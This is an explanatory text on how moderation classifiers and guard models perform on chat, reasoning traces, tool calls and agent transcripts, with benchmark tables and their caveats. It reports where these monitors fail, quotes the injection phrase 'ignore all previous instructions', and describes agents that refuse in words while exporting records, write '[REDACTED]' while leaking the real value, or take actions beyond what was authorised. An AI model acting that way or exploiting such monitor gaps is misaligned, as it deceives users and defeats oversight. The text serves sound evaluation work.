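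Markov and colleagues had run into the same problem while building OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Models they trained on public datasets did badly on text from OpenAI's own service. The public examples were usually short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, while the service's text was much longer and contained few-shot prompts, which are requests that include worked examples for the model to imitate. The models also learned false cues from the public data. One version gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets.

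The researchers measured how much their own data helped. They started with about 90,000 public examples, some labelled by their own annotators, then added 69,000 synthetic examples, then 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's traffic. The scores below are AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

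| Category | Public data | With synthetic examples | With OpenAI's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

AUPRC doesn't depend on one threshold, so a badly chosen cutoff can't explain the low scores in the first column. The comparison is less controlled than the one in ToxicChat because each step also made the training set bigger. But in all five categories, the 60,000 real examples helped more than the 69,000 synthetic ones had.

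Markov and colleagues also tried to bridge the gap with unlabelled traffic, using a method called domain adversarial training. It adds a second component, the critic, which reads the encoder's numerical summary of each text and tries to give public texts and OpenAI's texts different average values. The encoder learns to classify correctly while keeping that difference small:

minimise [ L_c + λ × max L_d ], where L_d = | average critic value on public text − average critic value on OpenAI's text |

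L_c is the ordinary classification loss, the critic is trained to maximise L_d, and λ (0.01 here) sets the weight of L_d. With only public labels, this method raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once labelled traffic was available, it raised the score only from 0.621 to 0.632. Differences between the two kinds of text therefore caused part of the problem. A developer can partly correct for them without labelled traffic, but labelled traffic improved the score much more.

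Labeled examples of harmful requests are expensive to collect because such requests are rare. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, only 3.4% of texts fell into any unwanted category, and 0.09% involved self-harm. When a model helped pick the samples, about 40% were unwanted.

OpenAI's endpoint, however, caught only 11.7% of the toxic requests in ToxicChat. It caught jailbreaks at nearly the same rate as the rest, so they aren't the main reason. Its precision was 84%, so it may have been set to flag only clear cases, or OpenAI's categories may leave out much of what Lin and colleagues called toxic. Either way, training on one company's chat traffic did not guarantee good recall on requests to another chatbot.

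### Newer guard models on the same test

ToxicChat is still in use as a test, including in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, which covers a guard model that reads a written policy. Guard models learn from prompts and replies, so they ought to do better on it than comment-trained classifiers. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives these scores, where "B" stands for billions of parameters:

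| Guard model | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 51.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 53.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B), strict | 69.5 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 70.8 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 71.5 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 72.9 |
| NemoGuard (8B) | 75.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B), loose | 82.8 |

All of them beat the 2023 classifiers, but several only match the small RoBERTa model that Lin and colleagues trained on about 5,000 chat requests, and both Llama Guards score well below it. That gap may partly reflect different criteria. Llama Guard checks for a list of hazards such as violent crime and hate, and a request can be offensive, or an attempted jailbreak, without clearly belonging to any of them.

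Qwen3Guard's two rows show how much its score depends on what a benchmark counts as unsafe. The model has a third label, "controversial", which strict mode counts as unsafe and loose mode counts as safe. Loose mode scores 13 points higher on ToxicChat, while strict mode scores higher on Aegis, another set of labelled prompts, with 90.8 against 76.3. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses the better mode for each benchmark in its averages, but a developer with unlabelled traffic couldn't tell which mode was better.

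The highest score on ToxicChat is 84.5, from *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). ToxicChat was still the model's weakest benchmark, even though the model's training data included the benchmark's training half. The paper reports a lead of 8.9 points over the best rival, but its table lists Qwen3Guard only in strict mode. The lead over Qwen3Guard in loose mode is 1.7 points.

The same model can get very different scores in different papers. *Exstill* (2026) reran several guard models and found 50.9 for Llama Guard 4 and 83.1 for Qwen3Guard in its better mode, close to the Qwen Team's figures. It also found 74.0 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the smaller version of OpenAI's guard model. But *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports only 26 for Llama Guard 4 and 30 for Llama Guard 3, also for the unsafe class. The cause could be the prompt format, the choice of test items or how the developers read the model's answer.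 It is therefore safer to compare scores within one of these papers than across them.

### Replies, and two classifiers that disagree

Seeing the chatbot's reply as well as the request barely helped Lin and colleagues' model judge the request. They had expected it to help, since a refusal indicates a problem with the request. The model scored 72.1 from the request alone, 63.3 from the reply alone and 72.6 from both. The 0.5-point gain from adding the reply was smaller than the variation between training runs.

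Judging the reply on its own is a separate task. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had shared by public link. They classified individual messages with a multilingual version of Detoxify, which is trained on comments, at a low threshold of 0.1, and with OpenAI's moderation endpoint, using its built-in flags.

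| | User messages flagged | Chatbot messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.9% | 3.2% |

Detoxify flags user messages more than twice as often as chatbot messages, while the endpoint flags chatbot messages slightly more often than user messages. Detoxify's low threshold can't explain this disagreement. To match the endpoint, Detoxify would have to flag fewer user messages and more chatbot messages, but changing the threshold moves both rates in the same direction.

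Yan and colleagues suggest that the two classifiers are calibrated differently for user and assistant writing. That may be right, but the classifiers would also produce this pattern if they detected different kinds of content. Detoxify would flag a user swearing at a bug in his code. The endpoint's violence category might flag a chatbot's calm description of a massacre that Detoxify would not flag.

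Without human labels, we can't tell which classifier is more accurate, or even whether either is wrong by its own definition. But whether users or chatbots appear more toxic depends on the classifier. Similar rates wouldn't show that the classifiers agree on individual messages, either. They flag 4.3% and 3.8% of user messages to Gemini, but these could be largely different messages.

The two agree that in all five services, conversations with more toxic user messages also have more toxic replies, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Yan and colleagues take this to mean that toxic users elicit toxic replies. Some of the correlation may come from the classifiers reacting to shared subject matter, since a reply naturally repeats words from the request.

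Repeating the content of a harmful prompt can also affect how a classifier judges the reply. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to summarise the harmful prompts from four safety benchmarks instead of responding to them. Each benchmark had its own classifier. On three of the benchmarks, including one that Perspective scores, the classifiers flagged summaries much more often than ordinary responses. On the fourth, HarmBench, the classifier is a fine-tuned language model, and it flagged summaries less often or about equally often. A faithful summary of a hateful text has to convey its hateful content. Whether that makes the summary harmful is a policy question, and a classifier that sees only the summary can't tell that the hateful content came from the user.

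Gugg and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts in the vocabulary of finance, chemical engineering, sports and social media. Perspective then flagged fewer of the models' responses, with the largest drop in the technical fields. The researchers conclude that specialist vocabulary makes the classifiers miss harmful text. They checked that the rewritten prompts kept their harmful intent, but people didn't label the responses, so it's also possible that the models answered a prompt about chemical engineering more politely.

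### Reasoning traces

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace can contain harmful material that the answer leaves out. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model works through ways of concealing it, then refuses. A classifier that checks only the answer will correctly pass the refusal, but anyone who can open the trace can read the methods.

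To test guard models on such text, Wu and colleagues collected 1,993 safe and unsafe prompts in English and Chinese. They gave the prompts to two ordinary open models and to versions of the same models altered to suppress refusals. This produced 5,000 usable sets of prompt, trace and answer. Three large language models labelled each part by majority vote. Eighteen guard models then judged the same material.

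| Guard model | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 75.8 | 66.3 | 70.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| PolyGuard (8B) | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |

Guard models have the lowest average F1 on reasoning traces, but as in HateBench, F1 partly reflects the share of harmful text, which is 57% for prompts, 46% for traces and 45% for answers. A model that flagged everything would score about 73 on prompts, 63 on traces and 62 on answers. This may explain much of the gap between prompts and traces. Answers and traces have almost the same share of harmful text, so the gap between them is better evidence that traces are harder to judge. That gap is small for the best models and about ten points or more for WildGuard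 and Llama Guard 4.

The labels are another weak point, since language models supplied nearly all of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, had people do the labelling and found a drop as well. In a pilot with 800 answers and 800 traces, they tabulate six tools on the output of three commercial models, and every tool scored lower on traces than on answers in every case. The drops ranged from 0.2 to 35.2 points. Their main test has 2,200 human-labelled traces, and it covers all three families of classifier:

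| Classifier | Traces from open models | Traces from commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 60.7 | 44.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.2 | 33.7 |
| WildGuard | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o with Llama Guard 3's instructions | 76.0 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o with instructions written for traces | 87.8 | 80.2 |

Perspective detected almost nothing, probably because a reasoning trace that works through a crime is methodical rather than rude. Perspective and the endpoint were also at a disadvantage because they received the trace without the user's question.

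GPT-4o, the general-purpose judge, gained 12 to 15 points when only its instructions changed. The better instructions told it to examine the steps, but they also explained the labelling scheme. Li and colleagues counted a trace as unsafe even if it only hinted at a harmful method without usable detail. A judge given this rule has an advantage over a guard model trained on a narrower definition, so the gain probably comes from both closer reading and access to the rules.

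Reasoning traces are hard to classify partly because they are long. Those in ReasoningShield are more than 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while ordinary answers in earlier benchmarks are under about 500. Traces also change direction. Li and colleagues observed classifiers passing a trace because it ended safely, even though it had described a harmful method halfway through.

In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled reasoning traces sentence by sentence and found that the meaning of some sentences depends on what the model does next. For example, "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" is real caution if the model then refuses, but a disclaimer covering the harm if it then helps. A classifier needs to read the later sentences to tell which it is.

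Training on traces seems to help. Li and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter guard model, trained on 7,000 traces, scored 91.8 on traces from open models and 81.4 on those from commercial models. But the advantage may not carry over fully to other tests. Qwen3Guard (4B), whose training data also included reasoning, scored 84.0 on its developers' hand-labelled set of reasoning output and 72.0 on the traces in TRACE.

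Even when a guard model correctly flags a text, the decision may be hard to check. Wu and colleagues took the few guard models that give explanations and compared the passages they cited with those that labellers had marked as evidence. The best model scored 14.9 out of 100 for overlap on traces, so a human reviewer must still search thousands of words for what triggered the flag.

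## Tool calls and agent transcripts

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to summarise last quarter's staff costs before a meeting. The agent opens a spreadsheet, writes the summary and then issues this tool call:

```
send_email(
  to = "Dana Keller",
  subject = "Q3 figures",
  attachment = "payroll_q3.xlsx"
)
```

Nothing in the call is rude, hateful or violent. If Dana Keller runs the finance department and the user wanted her to have the file, the call is routine. If she works for another company, the agent has given an outsider everybody's salary. The text is the same in both cases, so even a very good classifier can't distinguish them from the call alone.

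### What a classifier would need to know

The facts that decide the matter lie outside the call:

- what the spreadsheet contains
- whether Dana Keller belongs to the same organisation
- what the user asked for, and whether the user has since withdrawn permission
- whether the idea of sending the file came from the user or from a sentence in some document the agent opened
- whether the tool sends the message at once or saves a draft for approval

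Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write the task as a function of four inputs:

y = f(a, H, u, T)

Here, a is the proposed action, H is the history of earlier actions and their results, u is the user's request, and T is the set of tool descriptions. The output y is a safety label. A classifier trained on comments usually receives only the action a.

A better threshold can't make up for the missing inputs. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, states this exactly. Suppose a developer will accept missing a fraction β of violations. For any body of information I, there is a lowest possible rate of blocking harmless actions, roc_I(β), and no threshold or combination of classifiers that uses only I can go below it. If I′ contains everything in I and something more, then

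roc_I′(β) ≤ roc_I(β)

A classifier that sees only the payroll call must treat the leak and the routine message alike, so it can stop more leaks only by stopping more routine messages. The inequality also allows the two rates to be equal, because extra context may be irrelevant.

Some rules don't need a classifier. In Ray's running example, an assistant handles e-mail and payments. An ordinary program with reliable records can enforce a daily limit on transfers, or a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. But enforcing a ban on e-mailing personal information to unapproved recipients requires judging whether a message contains personal information, and that judgement can be wrong.

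A classifier may also receive the right context and not use it. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes an agent that is supposed to reconcile an invoice but instead pays it, with the correct vendor and amount. Every message looks fine, but the user authorised only a review. To test whether guard models notice this kind of mismatch, Jiao and Anderson used pairs of transcripts that had identical messages and an identical final action, and differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. All three guard models did no better than chance at giving the unsafe transcript the higher score. On other pairs, where one transcript contained openly harmful content, the models ranked the pair correctly more than 70% of the time.

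The tool pairs are a rather severe test because they come from two benchmark categories in which the edit only removes information from the tool's description, such as the unit of an amount or the type of a parameter. The agent then has to guess, which is a fault, but few people would call it unsafe in the sense used in Llama Guard's training data. Surprisingly, the guard models' internal activations did separate the pairs, with up to 94% ranked correctly. When Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, the separation almost vanished. This suggests that the activations reflect the mismatch even though the final label doesn't.

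The measurements below cover guard models and general-purpose judges, so the following predictions about how a comment-trained classifier would do on tool calls are untested guesses. Perspective detected almost nothing in harmful reasoning traces, even though those are written in sentences, so it would probably miss the payroll call too. It might also flag harmless commands, because words such as "kill" and "abort" are ordinary in computing.

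### Single actions

An agent can take a harmful action because its user wants harm, or because of a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an e-mail. Mou and colleagues' benchmark, TS-Bench, covers both cases. They ran agents built on three language models through existing safety tests and labelled each step as safe, controversial or unsafe. The steps from AgentHarm mostly concern harmful requests, while those from AgentDojo involve harmless requests and planted instructions meant to divert the agent.

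Controversial steps count as unsafe in the table. Mou and colleagues reported the recall figures, and the false positive rates are calculated from their accuracy figures and the numbers of safe and unsafe steps.

| Classifier | AgentHarm, recall | AgentHarm, false positive rate | AgentDojo, recall | AgentDojo, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 81.3% | 18% | 21.9% | 4% |
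| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 85.0% | 31% | 1.7% | 1% |
| ShieldAgent | 95.6% | 91% | 97.2% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 96.2% | 78% | 100% | 62% |
| TS-Guard | 97.0% | 46% | 89.5% | 7% |

Llama Guard 3 caught about four in five harmful steps on AgentHarm and about one in five on AgentDojo. Qwen3Guard caught 6 of AgentDojo's 352 harmful steps. A harmful request can often be recognized from the prompt, but an injected payment looks like any other payment. To catch it, the guard model has to detect that the user never asked for the payment and that the instruction came from a tool's output.

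The classifiers with high recall also had high false positive rates. GPT-4o, working as a general-purpose judge, caught every injected step in AgentDojo but flagged 62% of the safe ones. ShieldAgent, a guard model built for agents, performed similarly. An agent that had to stop at more than half of its harmless steps would be of little use.

TS-Guard, Mou and colleagues' own guard model, did far better on AgentDojo. It predicts whether the user's request is harmful and whether the proposed action is connected to an injected instruction, then rates the action. Its training data included prompt injections from another benchmark but no AgentDojo steps, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the result. On AgentHarm it still flagged almost half of the safe steps, though there are only 206 of these and many may come from requests that resemble harmful ones.

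General-purpose judges have improved since GPT-4o. *StepGuard* (2026) reports 93.9% accuracy for GPT-5.4 on the AgentDojo steps, compared with 55.7% for GPT-4o in *ToolSafe*. If the test set is unchanged, GPT-5.4's accuracy and F1 imply that it caught nearly all the injected steps with a false positive rate of about 8%. On the AgentHarm steps, its accuracy was only 68.8%. Strong judges may now be better at spotting an instruction from the wrong source than at deciding which steps of a dubious project are themselves unsafe.

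Neither kind of step covers a well-meaning agent that does a legitimate task carelessly. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) studied this with agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear YouTube history from a browser. The researchers added other entries to the history, so an agent that takes the shortcut of deleting everything completes the task but also destroys data the user wanted to keep.

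People labelled 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The judges were general-purpose models given the user's instruction, a screenshot, a structured description of the screen and the proposed action. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 79.9% right, GPT-5.1 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.2%. Gemini made no mistakes on 49 ordinary, allowed actions, but got only half right on the 58 actions taken from tasks with an added hazard. GPT-5.1 did best on those, with 56.9%. Since 31 of the 58 were allowed, answering "allowed" every time would have scored 53%.

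Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then used the Gemini judge to screen a working agent's actions on 45 hazardous tasks. Whenever the judge blocked an action, the agent received the judge's reason and could try again, up to twice.

| | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 28 | 17 | – |
| Agent with the judge | 28 | 15 | 2 |

The judge turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had previously succeeded. These changes are too few to show whether the judge helps, but the experiment does show that 80% accuracy on separate actions doesn't guarantee much protection over a whole task, especially when the judge misses the same hazards as the agent.

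A more general problem with such scores is that a judge changes what the agent does. When the judge blocks an action, the agent tries something else, which leads to actions that appear in no recorded run. Ray proves that error rates measured on recordings of unguarded agents need not determine how a guarded agent will behave. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan avoided this problem by testing the agent and judge together.

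### Safety knowledge and structured data

Tool calls usually come in formats such as JSON, which puts names and values inside nested brackets. A classifier has to parse this structure before it can judge the content. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much this matters.

The researchers began with runs in which agents had completed multi-step tasks without error. A program then altered one step in each copy, sometimes inserting text written by a language model. For example, it might add a fake password to a weather request or put "ignore all previous instructions" in a tool's output. Because the program made the change, the researchers knew where the fault was without having people search for it. They ended each run at the altered step and kept about 90 runs for each of 12 types of fault.

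Twenty models then judged the runs, 13 of them general-purpose judges and 7 guard models or commercial guardrail services. The table shows how often some of them flagged a run when asked only whether it was safe, with no list of risks.

| Model | Injection in a tool's output | Leak of personal information | Leak of a password or key | Mean of all 12 faults | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
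| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 2% | 100% | 35% | 14% | 2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 9% | 68% | 0% | 7% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 4% | 40% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 87% | 99% | 53% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 100% | 98% | 92% | 83% |

The means here are plain averages of the 12 detection rates. Chen and colleagues' printed averages for unsafe runs appear to include the harmless runs, which overstates the guard models' detection rates. Llama Guard 3's printed average, for example, is 19%, but the true figure is about 14%.

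Guard models passed nearly everything, and general-purpose judges flagged many harmless runs. Average accuracy across unsafe and harmless runs, with each group weighted equally, was about 55% for GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model, and 56% for Llama Guard 3, a guard model, where guessing gives 50%. Chen and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models consistently outperform guard models on such runs, but the table doesn't support so strong a claim for the safe-or-unsafe question.

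The guard models' means are also low partly because several of the 12 faults are software errors, such as a missing type or an unrequested extra argument. A model trained to recognise dangerous content wouldn't be expected to label these unsafe. The security faults are a better test. Llama Guard 3 caught every leak of personal information, a hazard it was trained to recognise, but only 2% of the injections in tool outputs.

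Giving judges a list of named risks to choose from helped some of them a lot. When Qwen3-14B was asked only whether a run was safe, it flagged 86% of the harmless runs. When it had to choose between "benign" and four named kinds of risk, it passed 84% of the harmless runs and picked the right kind of risk for 83% of the faulty ones. But gpt-oss-120b got worse with the same change, passing 41% of harmless runs instead of 65%, so a developer can't assume that more detailed instructions will help a particular judge.

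To find out what makes a good judge, Chen and colleagues compared the models' scores with their results on other tests. The correlation was 0.79 with a test of spotting false statements in text written from structured data, 0.63 with a coding test, and 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks. They conclude that the main obstacle is reading the format, not a lack of safety training.

That is plausible, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The structured-data test measures how well a model detects invented facts, and TraceSafe's faults include invented tools and values, so the two tests partly measure the same thing. The jailbreak test measures whether a model itself refuses a harmful request, not whether it notices misconduct in another agent's log. With only 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.05 is also compatible with a true one between about −0.4 and 0.5. It is safest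 not to treat a good jailbreak score as a reason to trust a model as a judge of tool calls.

### Refusing in words while acting

Developers sometimes check an agent by reading what it tells the user. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how misleading this can be. Its GAP benchmark tests agents, not classifiers, but it shows what a classifier would miss if it read only the agent's messages.

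Researchers gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law, and tried to persuade them to take forbidden actions such as exporting patient records. Fixed rules in code checked every tool call, and pattern matching identified refusals in the final message. A GAP case is a run in which the agent refuses in its text but also attempts a forbidden call. In one such case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried the clinical data and exported a document.

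Even with a system prompt that told the models to check authorisation before every call, there were 219 such cases in roughly 4,500 runs, or about 5%. GPT-5.2 did much worse with a prompt that encouraged tool use, attempting a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused in text.

Some of these cases are less serious than they sound, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the refusal in the last message, after all the tool calls had finished. An agent might have opened a record, realised it was confidential and declined to share it. The benchmark still counts the query as forbidden, which is reasonable because the agent shouldn't have opened the record. But this is a different failure from refusing a request and then carrying it out anyway. The researchers acknowledge that the order of events doesn't always show which happened.

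In some runs, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message in place of a social security number or password, but included the real value in its tool call. A classifier that screens only messages for personal information would miss the real value.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) instead compared separate runs, giving five open models each harmful request both as plain chat and with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The tool versions of the requests named specific tools, so the wording may explain part of the effect. In both studies, safe responses in chat were poor evidence of what the same model would do with tools.

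### Whole transcripts and input limits

Neither the final message nor a single call is enough, but many classifiers can't take the whole transcript. BERT and RoBERTa, the encoders inside many comment-trained classifiers, accept at most 512 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters of English. The runs in TraceSafe go beyond 22,000 characters, so less than a tenth of a long one would fit. Keeping only the beginning would give the classifier mostly instructions and tool descriptions, while keeping only the end would give it the agent's closing message, which may be a polite refusal.

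Guard models accept longer inputs, but that doesn't mean they judge them well. *AgentDoG* (2026) tested a range of guard models on ATBench, a set of 500 synthetic transcripts with about nine turns each, half of them unsafe. A transcript counts as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe:

y = unsafe ⇔ there is at least one step i for which Unsafe(tᵢ) is true

This definition matters because an agent may do damage in the middle of a run and finish with a harmless summary. Under this definition, a run also counts as safe if the agent spots an attack and declines to follow it, even though the transcript contains the attack. The false positive rates below follow from the published recall and precision.

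| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 2.8% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 6.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 10.8% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 16.4% | 0% |
| NemoGuard | 41.2% | 41% |
| PolyGuard | 87.6% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.6% | 18% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 95.6% | 10% |

Llama Guard 3 found 17 of the 250 unsafe runs and raised no false alarms. Its developers built it to judge the latest message in a conversation, and *AgentDoG* attributes its low recall to unsafe steps in the middle of a run. NemoGuard flagged safe and unsafe runs equally often, so its verdicts did not help distinguish them. ShieldGemma's input limit was too short for the transcripts, so the researchers evaluated it by a different method, which makes its results less comparable with the others.

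The two best results have caveats. GPT-5.2 was one of four models that first labeled ATBench, though people then reviewed every transcript on which the four disagreed and a fifth of the rest. AgentDoG, a guard model from the researchers who built ATBench, was trained on transcripts produced by the same process as the test transcripts, but with different tools.

Later results suggest that at least one of these advantages was large. Jiao and Anderson also ran AgentDoG on ATBench and found a macro-F1 of about 62, whereas the original figures imply about 93. For Llama Guard 3 they found about 39, close to the 40 implied by the original figures. *StepGuard* likewise reports only 65.9% accuracy on ATBench for GPT-5.4, although the older GPT-5.2 had reached 90%. The benchmark or the prompts may have changed between the papers.

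Jiao and Anderson's own method shows how much familiarity with a benchmark can raise a classifier's score. They trained a small classifier on a language model's internal activations, using transcripts from six benchmarks. Its best version averaged 86.2 on transcripts from the same benchmarks that were not used in training. When they left each benchmark out of training in turn and tested on it, the average fell to 65.7. In that comparison, AgentDoG averaged 61.1 and Llama Guard 3 averaged 51.8. A guard that always answered "safe" would score about 33 on a balanced set.

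Length itself may be less of a problem than these figures suggest. In TraceSafe, accuracy stayed level as runs grew longer and rose for the longest ones. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because tool descriptions dominate a short run, while a long one contains more of the agent's behaviour. But every faulty run in TraceSafe ends at the fault, so a judge never has to find a bad step followed by 30 harmless ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about transcripts that continue after the fault.

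### Cutting a transcript into segments

A developer whose classifier has a short input limit can cut the transcript into segments, score each one and flag the run if any segment is flagged. This rule matches *AgentDoG*'s definition, under which one bad step makes a run unsafe. But every segment adds another chance of a false alarm.

Suppose the classifier flags 2% of harmless segments, and its errors on different segments are independent. A harmless run of n segments escapes only if every segment does, so the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the run is

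P = 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

For 50 segments this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The table gives the result for other lengths and for a classifier with a much lower false positive rate.

| Segments in the run | 2% per segment | 0.1% per segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 200 | 98% | 18% |

To flag only 2% of harmless 50-segment runs, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.04% per segment, or one in 2,500. Most of the rates measured on tool calls are much higher. At its 4% rate on AgentDojo steps, Llama Guard 3 would flag about 30% of harmless nine-step runs, and TS-Guard, at 7%, would flag about half.

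Errors in a real transcript are rarely independent. A run about computer security will mention attacks and passwords throughout, so if one segment triggers the classifier, others probably will too. The false alarms then pile up in a few runs and leave more of the others clean. Suppose that a tenth of harmless runs are about such subjects and have a false positive rate of 11% per segment, while the rest have a rate of 1%. The average is still 2%, but the share of 50-segment runs with at least one false alarm is now

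0.1 × (1 − 0.89⁵⁰) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) ≈ 0.46

So correlation lowers the figure from 64% to 46%. If every segment of a run got the same verdict, it would be 2%. This helps most users, but not the security engineer in the example, whose runs the classifier flags almost every time.

The size of the correlation depends on the classifier and the work, so a developer can't calculate it from the false positive rate per segment. The developer can instead run the whole procedure on complete harmless transcripts and count how many it flags.

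Segments also create the opposite problem, because a harm can depend on two events that never appear in the same segment. In the payroll example, the agent might open the spreadsheet in segment 3, which is part of its job, and send it in segment 40 as an attachment with an unremarkable name. Each segment looks harmless by itself. Overlapping the segments helps only when the two events are close together. Repeating the user's request at the top of every segment would help more often, because it would at least show the judge that nobody asked for an e-mail.

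### Harm by omission

An agent can also do harm by leaving something undone. While repairing a customer database, it might make an unencrypted copy and never delete it. Every step it took was necessary for the repair, and the transcript contains no sentence or command for a classifier to flag.

*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such missing steps unfulfilled obligations. In one real run, an agent added a "remember me" option to a web application and stopped once the tests passed. It had not written the check that rejects expired sessions, so an old login cookie would still work.

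GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the security failures in programming runs where the code worked. With GLM-5.3 as the agent, 57% of the runs failed to do something required and 30% did something forbidden. These figures depend on one model's judgement, and the two categories can overlap, since a programmer could also describe leaving out a required check as writing insecure code, which is forbidden. The tasks also came from a benchmark designed to expose security flaws, so the rates will be lower in everyday programming.

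The benchmark contains 240 transcripts of real programming and command-line runs. Half have at least one unfulfilled obligation, and the other half come from new runs of the same tasks and have none. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the labels, and two software engineers reviewed them. The models had to list the missing steps.

| Model | Missing steps found | Incomplete runs with any step listed | Complete runs with any step listed |
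|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0% | 93% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 91% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.2% | 63% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 5.6% | 29% | 17% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 (4B) | 1.8% | 27% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama Guard 3 never listed anything, partly because its developers trained it to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". The last two columns are fairer to the guard models, since a model only has to give some sign that a step is missing. Even there, Qwen3Guard and AgentDoG 1.5 reacted to incomplete runs only slightly more often than to complete ones. The best general-purpose judges noticed that something was missing in more than nine runs out of ten, but found only about half of the missing steps. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had an advantage, since it drafted the labels and decided whether a model's answer matched them.

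Here the problem's position in the transcript did matter. Feng and colleagues found that five general-purpose judges identified an average of 43% of the missing steps when the earliest obligation arose within the last four actions of a run, and 25% when more than 16 actions followed it.

A check that approves or blocks one action at a time also cannot catch omissions. Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent pays, it has not broken the rule, because it may still confirm later, and blocking the payment would stop an agent that was going to comply. If the agent then stops without confirming, the check has no later action to block. Feng and colleagues therefore run their check when the agent tries to finish. A guard model they trained to list missing steps reads the full transcript and sends the list back to the agent. This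 raised the share of programming tasks that the agent completed securely from 6.5% to 15.1%.

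## Identity terms as false evidence of hate

Classifiers can misjudge a sentence even when no further context is needed to see that it is harmless. Early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon and colleagues traced the error to the training data, where "gay" appeared far more often in toxic comments than in others.

### How a group's name becomes a warning sign

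"Gay" appears in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Bayes' rule converts these figures into the share of comments containing the word that are toxic:

P(toxic | word) = P(word | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(word)

About 9.6% of the comments in Dixon and colleagues' general test set are toxic, so for "gay" the result is 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%. The last column of the table shows the results of the same calculation for other terms. Its figures are rough because the published frequencies are rounded.

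| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of its uses that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

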